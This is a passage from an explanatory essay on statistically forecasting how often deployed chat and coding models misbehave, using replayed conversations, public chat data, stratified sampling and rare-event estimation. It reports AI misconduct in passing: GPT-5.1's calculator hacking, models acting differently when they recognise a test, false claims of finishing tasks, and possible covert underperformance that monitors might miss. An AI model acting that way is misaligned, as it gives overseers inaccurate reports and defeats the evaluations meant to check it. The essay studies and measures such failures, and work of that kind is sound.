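Both corrections counted against the researchers' own method, which is a reason to trust their account. They also decline to call the final win over the challenging prompts confirmatory, although its p-value is below the usual 0.05, because they corrected the comparison after seeing the answers. That win comes mostly from three categories in which the fitted lines were very inaccurate. For non-violent wrongdoing, for instance, the forecast from the challenging prompts was 0.7 per 100,000, and the real rate was 11.4.

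### Failures that nobody had listed

A forecast covers only failures that someone has thought to count, so the researchers also ran an automated search for new kinds of misaligned behaviour. It found none in the real GPT-5.4 traffic. From about 700,000 conversations, they conclude that no new kind occurred more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 turns. A failure at that rate would appear about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

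The conclusion assumes that the search never misses a failure that occurs at least ten times, but there is little evidence for this. The only new misalignment known to the researchers in this traffic is calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. They report that a search of replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, examined in retrospect, and the behaviour was common at the time. According to OpenAI, the method cannot detect failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages at this scale.

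### Where the errors came from

A replay can go wrong because the old conversations differ from the new ones, or because the set-up in which the model writes its replies differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two with a further replay, in which GPT-5.4 rewrote replies in conversations that people had actually held with GPT-5.4. The total error is then a product:

forecast / real rate = (replay of old conversations / replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations / real rate)

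The first factor holds the model and the set-up fixed, so it measures the change in conversation prefixes. The second holds the conversations fixed, so it measures the *environment*, which includes the sampling software and the tools. The factors can cancel. If old conversations halve the estimated rate of a failure and the environment doubles it, the forecast is exactly right despite both errors.

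The largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking forecast. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product's, a problem they have since addressed.

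Weighting a replayed sample can correct only the first factor, as in the earlier example of a product that lacked the test's safety instructions. Before any release, the developer can check for error from the second factor by replaying the *current* model on its own conversations and comparing the resulting failure rate with the rate already measured in use.

A developer can also use past forecast errors to set the bound. In the running example, 41 failures in 10,000 random turns gave an upper bound of 0.53 percent, which accounts only for random sampling error. The developer could use the ratios of real rate to forecast in GPT-5.4's 20 categories as conformal scores. For 90 percent confidence, it would multiply its forecast of 0.41 percent by the 19th smallest ratio, 3.5, to get a bound of about 1.4 percent. For 95 percent, it would use the largest ratio, 21, to get a bound of about 8.5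 percent. This assumes that the developer's next error is exchangeable with OpenAI's 20, which is doubtful for another product and for an improved environment. Still, it gives a better idea of the uncertainty than the binomial bound alone. A developer with several past releases should use its own ratios.

### Coding agents

Tools are the hardest part of a product to reproduce, and they matter most for coding agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to forecast.

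Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the tools, on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to the company's coding agent, Codex. This second model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. To measure realism, they showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulation was made without the extra material, and 49.5 percent of the time when it was made with all of it. Random guessing would give 50 percent.

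Realistic tool responses are useful only if the replays also produce accurate failure rates. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks in this set-up, its rates of misaligned behaviour were close to the real ones. Because the model was the same, this check tested the environment but not whether replays can forecast a different model's failure rates.

OpenAI has since used the method in its release documents. In the GPT-5.5 system card, it estimates that GPT-5.5 is slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 on internal coding tasks, with nearly all of the difference in low-severity cases. OpenAI calls the pipeline for ChatGPT conversations "still experimental" in the card and warns of sometimes significant biases. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as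 Sol, another OpenAI model. Both results compare models within a simulation, the use best supported by the earlier record.

### Whether the model can tell that it is in a test

Replay also helps when a model behaves better on prompts it recognises as tests. Such a model's failure rate on test prompts will be too low even if their topics and languages match real use exactly.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked it to classify each as real use or a test. It classified 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as tests, compared with 98.9 to 100 percent of items from standard evaluations. The usual clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

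The model's private reasoning shows a similar pattern. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how its work would be overseen or judged in 0.12 percent of real conversations and 0.076 percent of replayed ones, but in 62 to 76 percent of tests designed to measure misalignment. A reply under the forum version by Williams and colleagues suggests that the replayed figure is lower than the real one because tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it, happen less often in a replay without simulated tools. These surprises, according to the reply, prompt the model to reason that it may be in a test.

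These figures have limits. GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations, so the earlier replies were in its own style. A new model might notice that it had not written them. Measures based on the model's reasoning also work only if the reasoning reveals what the model is doing, and that may not last. Transformer, a publication on AI, quotes OpenAI as saying that if GPT-6 Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it."

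### Change from week to week

Even a perfect replay gives a reliable forecast only if the failure rate is stable, and the typical failure rate varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next.

Some of the weekly variation is probably chance. The 200,000 conversations with GPT-5 span about 14 weeks, or about 14,000 a week. If the weekly rates come from that sample, a failure that occurs 10 times per 100,000 turns would appear once or twice in a typical week, and the measured rate could easily double or fall to zero even if neither the model nor its users changed. Updated system prompts explain part of the rest, so the study does not establish how fast users' conversations were changing.

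The real rates for GPT-5.4 come from two weeks in March. Because failure rates change over time, a forecast that was accurate for those weeks could be wrong by June. A developer who makes a claim about three months of use should therefore repeat the measurement during that time.

### What the test shows about new users

The test does not show that changes in the user population hardly matter, even though they produced much smaller errors than the environment did. The conversations used for the forecast ended about six weeks before those used to check it began. Both sets came from the same product and passed through the same filters, and most of the people in the March traffic had presumably used ChatGPT in the winter too. The study included nothing like a launch in a new country or a sudden influx of schoolchildren.

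OpenAI's worst category was off by a factor of 2.5, a substantial error, even though the users were largely the same. The error in the running example was only slightly larger. There, the skewed sample gave a failure rate of 0.155 percent, and the real rate was 0.41 percent, about 2.6 times as high.

People who withhold their data are missing from both the forecast and the check, so comparing the two cannot reveal the error from leaving them out. In the earlier example, users share half of their emotional conversations and 90 percent of the rest. A replay of the log would forecast a failure rate of 0.34 percent, and the log after release would show the same rate, but the true rate among all users would be 0.41 percent. The comparison can also miss grader errors, because the same grader marks both sets of replies. A good match therefore validates the forecast only for the kind of traffic in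 the log, and the bounds for missing groups still apply to everyone else.

### Replaying public conversations

The closest thing to a test on different users comes from WildChat, the public dataset of volunteers' conversations. Williams and colleagues had three models each rewrite the final reply in 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, and compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT. The predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using recent logs. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure in 63.9 percent of comparisons, a little better than chance.

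The gap between 1.75 and 2.44 is smaller than one might expect, given that the volunteers were different people writing to much weaker models two or three years earlier. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences, and errors in particular categories can be large even when the average is close. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models and found that 95 percent of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If WildChat gives a rate of 50 per 100,000, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 550.

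The forecasts were worst for six kinds of failure that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. These include false claims to have finished a job and false statements about tools. They report errors about 37 times larger for these six categories than for others. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of only 3.6 times that they report across all eight misalignment categories, six of which are the agentic ones. The two figures must have been calculated differently, perhaps because a forecast close to zero can produce an enormous ratio. Forecasts for the agentic categories were also significantly worse on the likelihood-based score, so the finding that they were worse is more secure than the figure of 37.

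A simple explanation for the weakness is that most of the sampled WildChat conversations are short and few involve long tasks with tools. About two-thirds have at most two user messages, and 3 percent consist of only a greeting. Weighting WildChat to match the published mix of ChatGPT's topics and languages might improve the forecasts for ordinary chat, but it could not supply the missing agentic tasks, because the overlap condition fails for them.

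An outside evaluator might still use WildChat, because the realistic alternative is usually invented prompts. Anyone can replay the same conversations with models from several companies, which no company can do with its rivals' private logs. If a failure occurs three times per 100,000 turns, a sample of 100,000 turns has a 95 percent chance of including it at least once. The replays can also reveal faults specific to one model. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared in them at a rate similar to that in real use, although the volunteers' original conversations were with models that did not have this fault.

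Outside evaluators usually cannot read a model's private reasoning, but forecasts made without it were only slightly less accurate on average. For misalignment, the average error rose from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, presumably because a grader who sees only a confident answer cannot detect the uncertainty behind it.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also appear in results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. This agreement is surprising, given how much those scenarios differ from everyday chats. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may partly measure general quality,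 such as how well a model follows instructions or admits ignorance. They also had to guess some of the model names in the Petri results from release dates. Some of the models GPT-5.4 judged were also made by OpenAI, although a different OpenAI judge gave almost the same order.

Agreement between two tests is weaker evidence than agreement with real use. Sheahan and Carroll could check the WildChat failure rates only against ChatGPT's traffic, and WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's models. Another company could test whether the method works for its own users by replaying WildChat with a model it has already released and comparing the results with its logs. It could publish the size of the error without revealing any private conversations.

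## Collecting new data where weights cannot help

Weighting and replay reuse conversations the developer already has. The developer should collect and grade new conversations instead if a group has no test cases, if a few cases largely determine the estimate, or if the system may behave differently with real users than it did in the test. Weighting is enough if every group has plenty of realistic test cases and only the proportions are wrong.

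In the running example, every group has some test cases, but two failures in emotional conversations account for about half of the weighted estimate. If staff scripted those conversations, real ones may also fail at a different rate. The developer can settle this with fairly little work by grading, say, 300 real emotional conversations. If their true failure rate is 2 percent, like that of the scripted ones, the chance of seeing 12 or more failures is only about 2 percent. If it is 6 percent, the chance is about 95 percent.

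### How many cases to draw from each group

In *stratified sampling*, the developer decides in advance how many cases to take from each group and draws them at random within the group. The estimate is the average of the groups' measured failure rates, weighted by their shares of use. Its variance is

p₁²σ₁²/n₁ + p₂²σ₂²/n₂ + … + pₖ²σₖ²/nₖ

where pᵢ is a group's share of use, σᵢ is the standard deviation of its outcomes and nᵢ is its number of test cases.

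One more case in group i lowers the variance by about pᵢ²σᵢ²/nᵢ². If this reduction is larger in one group than in another, the developer can improve the estimate by moving a case from the second group to the first. At the best allocation, the reduction is therefore the same in every group, so nᵢ is proportional to pᵢσᵢ. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026), which uses this rule to decide which items people should label, credits it to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman.

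| Group | Share of use | Standard deviation | Product | Share of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine chats | 0.6 | 0.032 | 0.0190 | 35% |
| Less-tested languages | 0.3 | 0.071 | 0.0212 | 39% |
| Long emotional conversations | 0.1 | 0.140 | 0.0140 | 26% |

The standard error is the sum of the products divided by √n. With 10,000 prompts, it is 0.054 percentage points, compared with 0.16 for the original test after weighting and 0.064 for a random sample of real use. The developer should also have about 75 transcripts of failures to learn from, instead of the 41 in a random sample.

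A developer who has already run the original test can add to it rather than start again. Adding 1,000 prompts, about 700 of them emotional conversations and 300 in less-tested languages, would cut the standard error from 0.16 to 0.08 points. Adding 10,000 prompts in the old proportions would cut it only to 0.11.

If some cases cost more to collect or grade, the developer should divide each group's product by the square root of its cost per case. A group whose cases cost four times as much gets half as many cases as another group with the same product. This rule is designed only to estimate the overall rate. A developer who wants to publish a bound for each group needs enough cases in every group. *TS-Neyman* (2026), which adjusts the allocation as results arrive, recommends setting a minimum for each group.

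### When the assumed failure rates are wrong

The best allocation depends on the failure rates that the test is supposed to measure. The table shows what happens when the developer allocates 10,000 prompts based on wrong guesses about those rates.

| Assumption behind the allocation | Routine | Less-tested languages | Emotional | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct failure rates | 3,500 | 3,900 | 2,600 | 0.054 points |
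| All groups fail equally often | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 0.064 points |
| Emotional conversations fail as rarely as routine chats | 4,400 | 4,900 | 700 | 0.067 points |
| Rates for routine and emotional conversations swapped | 7,750 | 1,950 | 300 | 0.096 points |

Even the last plan, which ranks the groups' risks backwards, beats the original test. More importantly, a wrong guess about failure rates makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the estimate is correct on average for any choice of groups and any allocation with at least one case in each group. If real emotional conversations fail 6 percent of the time instead of the assumed 2 percent, the plan in the first row still gives an average estimate of 0.81 percent, which is the true overall failure rate.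 Wrong figures for each group's share of use would still bias the result.

The developer can get rough failure rates from a pilot. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) grades ten cases from each group first, adds half a success and half a failure to each group's counts so that no group appears perfectly consistent, and then allocates the remaining budget. Ten cases per group are too few to measure rare failures. In the running example, 77 percent of such pilots would contain no failures. Every group would then get the same estimated rate of 4.5 percent, and the developer would divide the remaining prompts in proportion to each group's share of use. The previous model's failure rates in each group are probably a better starting point.

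Liu and colleagues base their guesses on a cheaper model, which answers each question ten times. They group the questions by how much its answers disagree, then add a constant to each group's estimated spread so that no group is sampled at more than about 1.7 times the rate of another. On benchmarks with known answers, the method needed 22.9 percent fewer labels on average than uniform sampling for the same precision. An alternative that gave each question its own selection probability did not beat uniform sampling. The cheaper model was often confident about questions on which the larger one was uncertain, and those questions got very large weights when sampled. A weak predictor of failure is therefore safer for deciding how many cases to draw from each group than for choosing individual cases.

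### Following up people who opted out

No allocation helps with people whose conversations the developer can't use. Survey researchers have a standard remedy, which Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed in 1946 for surveys by post. The researchers mail everyone a questionnaire, draw a random sample of the people who don't reply, and send interviewers to them. The few interviews then stand for all the nonrespondents:

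R̂ = (1 − m)R̂c + mR̂f

Here m is the share that did not respond, R̂c is the rate among those who did, and R̂f is the rate in the follow-up sample.

A chatbot developer could do something similar with a small paid study. The developer would pick opted-out accounts at random, with probabilities proportional to the number of turns each account sends, and ask each person for permission to test one randomly chosen turn. The consent would cover only this test, and the payment should not depend on what the conversation contains.

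In the earlier example, the log was missing 20 percent of turns, and the failure rate was 0.41 percent in the log and 1 percent among the missing turns. Suppose the developer obtains 500 of the missing turns and finds five failures. The combined estimate is then the correct rate of 0.53 percent, with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points.

The upper bound improves far more. With 10,000 logged turns and no information about the others, the developer could say only that the overall rate was below about 20.4 percent. Five failures in 500 turns give an upper bound of 2.1 percent for the missing part, and the overall bound falls to 0.84 percent. (Each of the two bounds holds with 95 percent confidence, so together they hold with at least 90 percent.)

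These 500 turns may cost more than the other 10,000, but the allocation rule still justifies them. If a consented turn costs 100 times as much as a logged one, the best plan in this example is to collect about 390 consented turns for every 10,000 logged ones.

Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, calculate how many nonrespondents a researcher needs to study to detect a bias. The number ranges from 7, when many people are missing and they differ greatly from the rest, to 20,408, when few are missing and they differ little. Researchers seldom know in advance which case they are in. These figures assume an outcome that occurs half the time, and a bias in rare failures is harder to detect. The developer would need to study about 1,100 of the missing turns for the gap between 0.41 and 1 percent to be twice its standard error.

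The weakness of this approach is that people may refuse a second time. If only 30 percent of those invited accept, the turns of those who decline still make up 14 percent of use, and without further assumptions the upper bound is again above 14 percent. Payment may also attract people with less to hide. People may write differently if they know that someone will test their conversations, so it is better to ask for turns from before the invitation, if the developer still has them and its privacy rules permit the request.

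### Oversampling where failures are likely

Even a perfect random sample contains almost no examples of very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 turns, a random sample of 100,000 turns will contain one example on average and none 37 percent of the time.

Suppose an automatic filter flags 1 percent of user messages as risky. The developer draws 50,000 flagged messages and 50,000 unflagged ones, has the model reply, and grades the replies. Flagged messages are 1 percent of use but half of the sample, so each gets a weight of 0.02, and each unflagged message gets 1.98. The result depends on how many failures follow flagged messages.

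| Failures that follow flagged messages | Average weight of failing turns in real use | Relative standard error | Worth in random turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.59 | 126% | 63,000 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 100% | 100,000 |
| 90% | 0.22 | 46% | 460,000 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 20% | 2.5 million |

As before, the precision depends on the average weight of the failing turns. That average was 6.2 in the developer's original test, which had too few of the conversations that fail. Here the developer deliberately oversampled flagged turns, so the failures among them have very small weights.

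If the filter is a poor guide, as in the first row, the design is worse than a random sample. Li and colleagues give the same warning about rare-event simulation in general, and add that a bad design can have infinite variance. The usual protection is to draw part of the sample from ordinary use. If that part is a tenth of the sample, no turn can have a weight above 10.

An estimate can look precise without guaranteeing that failures are rare. In the 90 percent row, the developer expects 45 failures among the flagged turns and 0.05 among the unflagged ones. In 95 percent of samples, the unflagged turns contain no failures, and the estimate looks precise at 0.9 per 100,000. But zero failures in 50,000 unflagged turns are compatible with a rate as high as 6 per 100,000, six times the true overall rate. A random sample of 100,000 turns with one failure would give a smaller upper limit, 4.7 per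 100,000. To guarantee that a failure is rare, the developer still has to test a great many turns that look harmless.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested designed sampling on school mathematics problems whose names and numbers can be changed. Failures were highly concentrated. In one template, 82 percent of the failures of OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b occurred when one fraction was 2/7. The method finds such values in a first round of tests, samples them more often, and uses the known weights to correct for the oversampling. It needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling in the best case and 3.7 times fewer in another.

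Real conversations don't have a short list of numbers to vary, so a developer should expect smaller gains. Kim and colleagues also left out combinations of model and template with too few observed failures, the cases where a safety evaluator would most want help.

### Rare replies to a single prompt

A model can also answer the same message safely thousands of times and then harmfully once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. When Llama-3.1-8B always produced its most probable words, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. When it produced 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them.

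Angell and colleagues measure such rare replies with less work by altering the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often. They sample replies from this unsafe version and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The same kind of ratio made old replies useless for testing a new model, but here the researchers choose which model writes the replies. They can let the unsafe version write only the first few words before the original model takes over, which keeps the ratio from growing with the length of the reply.

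In an ideal design, every harmful reply would become more likely by the same factor. If that raised the harmful share from 0.01 percent to 50 percent, 500 replies would be as informative as 5 million ordinary ones. The actual reduction in replies needed was 10 to 20 times, because the unsafe version makes some harmful replies more likely by a larger factor than others. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that weighting can miss failures that the amplified model rarely produces. It therefore relies mainly on extrapolating the failure rate from the amplified model to the original, and uses the weighted estimate as a check.

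*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) has since estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, this one doesn't need examples of the failure to start from. But it was tested on models of at most 2.6 billion parameters, and for the rarest events about 95 percent of estimates were within a factor of 16 of the true probability.

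Each of these probabilities applies to a single prompt, so they don't give a failure rate for users. Wording alone can change them greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19 percent for the worst rephrasing. An evaluator who tests one wording per topic therefore learns little about how often users' requests on that topic lead to harmful answers. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a reliable grader, and the experiments covered only single-turn requests to models that do not reason before answering.

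Outside evaluators can't alter a company's model, but the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's replies. It finds the prompts that produced the most severe tenth of responses, searches for similar prompts that do at least as badly, takes the worst tenth of those, and repeats. Three steps reach behaviour with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, the researchers estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 produce extremely long answers. Their prompts are random strings of word fragments, though, and they say the results don't estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

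### Forecasting the worst of many queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small test to a much larger number of queries. They measure each test query's probability of producing the bad behaviour and use only the ten highest probabilities. On a suitable logarithmic scale, these tend to lie on a straight line that the researchers can extend.

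Suppose that the riskiest 1 percent of queries each have a probability of failure of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 0.1 percent at least 10⁻⁵. The exponent shrinks by a sixth, from 6 to 5. The method assumes that it shrinks by another sixth each time the share of queries falls by a factor of ten, to 4.2 and then 3.5. The worst of 100,000 queries would then have a probability of failure of about 10⁻³·⁵, or one in 3,000, even though the test may have included only 1,000 queries and produced no failures.

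Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all their misuse settings, 72 percent of forecasts were that accurate, and 34 percent were too low. They extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. Because each forecast is based on ten queries, a different test set can change it considerably.

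The test queries and the later ones also came from the same source, so the results don't show how accurate the forecasts would be if the user mix changed. Extrapolation can make up for a small test, but the test must still be representative. Suppose that, in the example above, all the riskiest queries are of a kind ten times as common in use as in the test. The worst of 100,000 real queries would then resemble the worst of a million test queries, and its probability would be nearly four times the forecast.

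### What a search can fail to find

Every test has a detection limit, a rate below which it would probably miss a failure. Williams and colleagues put this limit at 0.0029 percent for new kinds of misalignment in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. They assumed that at most ten new kinds existed and divided a 5 percent risk of error equally among them, which gives a 0.5 percent chance of missing any one kind that occurs at that rate.

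The limit also depends heavily on the assumption that the search can recognise a new problem from ten examples. If it needed 50, the limit would be 0.01 percent, more than three times as high. The calculation also treats the conversations as independent. If each affected person in the sample contributed five failures, a problem occurring at the stated limit would appear in the conversations of about four people, and the chance of seeing fewer than ten examples would be 9 percent instead of 0.5 percent. Such repeated failures from one person are unlikely in a random sample of ChatGPT's traffic but quite possible for a small product.

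A rate just under the limit would still produce about 28,000 failures in a billion turns. The limit also applies to traffic after release. A replay of 200,000 conversations before release has a limit of 0.01 percent by the same formula.

Kaur derives a related limit for fixed benchmarks. Suppose an evaluator can run 100,000 independent prompts and wants to distinguish a harm rate from one half as large. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a test with no failures reduces the odds of the higher rate by less than half. For harm rates this low, Kaur advises against asking for bigger benchmarks and recommends other evidence, such as attack procedures that separate unsafe models from acceptable ones.

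### Measuring again after release

After release, the developer can compare the forecast with a new random sample of real use, as Williams and colleagues did for the period 7 to 21 days after GPT-5.4 came out.

It helps to split the difference between forecast and result in two:

change in R = Σ (new share − old share) × old failure rate + Σ new share × (new failure rate − old failure rate)

Suppose the developer forecast an overall failure rate of 0.41 percent and measures 0.57 percent. Emotional conversations have replaced some routine chats, growing from 10 to 12 percent of turns, and their failure rate is 3 percent instead of 2. The changed mix accounts for 0.04 percentage points of the difference and the higher failure rate for 0.12. New weights would have corrected only the first part. To explain the second, the developer has to read the failing transcripts and check whether the test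 reproduced the product correctly.

How often to repeat the measurement depends on how quickly the developer needs to notice a problem. With 5,000 graded turns a week and a true failure rate of 0.41 percent, the developer expects about 20 failures. An alarm set at 32 failures would go off in about 1 percent of weeks if the rate had not changed, and in 94 percent of weeks if it had doubled. The chance of at least one false alarm over three months is 14 percent, so the developer should respond to an alarm first by grading a larger sample, rather than by issuing a public correction. With only 1,000 turns a week, the developer would expect about four failures and could easily miss a doubling, so pooling several weeks would be better.

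The user mix is easier to track, because automatic labels for language, topic and length don't require anyone to grade responses. The developer can work out in advance how far the mix can shift before its claim is in doubt. Suppose it claims a failure rate below 0.6 percent and the upper bound from 10,000 random turns is 0.53 percent, which leaves a margin of 0.07 percentage points. Each percentage point of turns that shifts from routine chats to emotional conversations adds 0.019 points to the overall rate, or 0.024 if the developer cautiously assumes that emotional conversations fail 2.5 percent of the time. At the cautious figure, the claim is in doubt once emotional conversations grow by about three points, to 13 percent of turns, so the developer should draw a new sample by then.

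The threshold for an untested kind of use should be lower. If the developer assumes that a new kind of conversation may fail at ten times the average rate, it uses up the same 0.07 points when it reaches about 2 percent of turns. A launch in a new country could push such conversations past that level within days.

Some changes call for new data even if the mix stays the same. New system instructions or tools can alter the failure rate in every group. A new consent screen can change who is in the log, in which case the follow-up of people who opted out also needs repeating.
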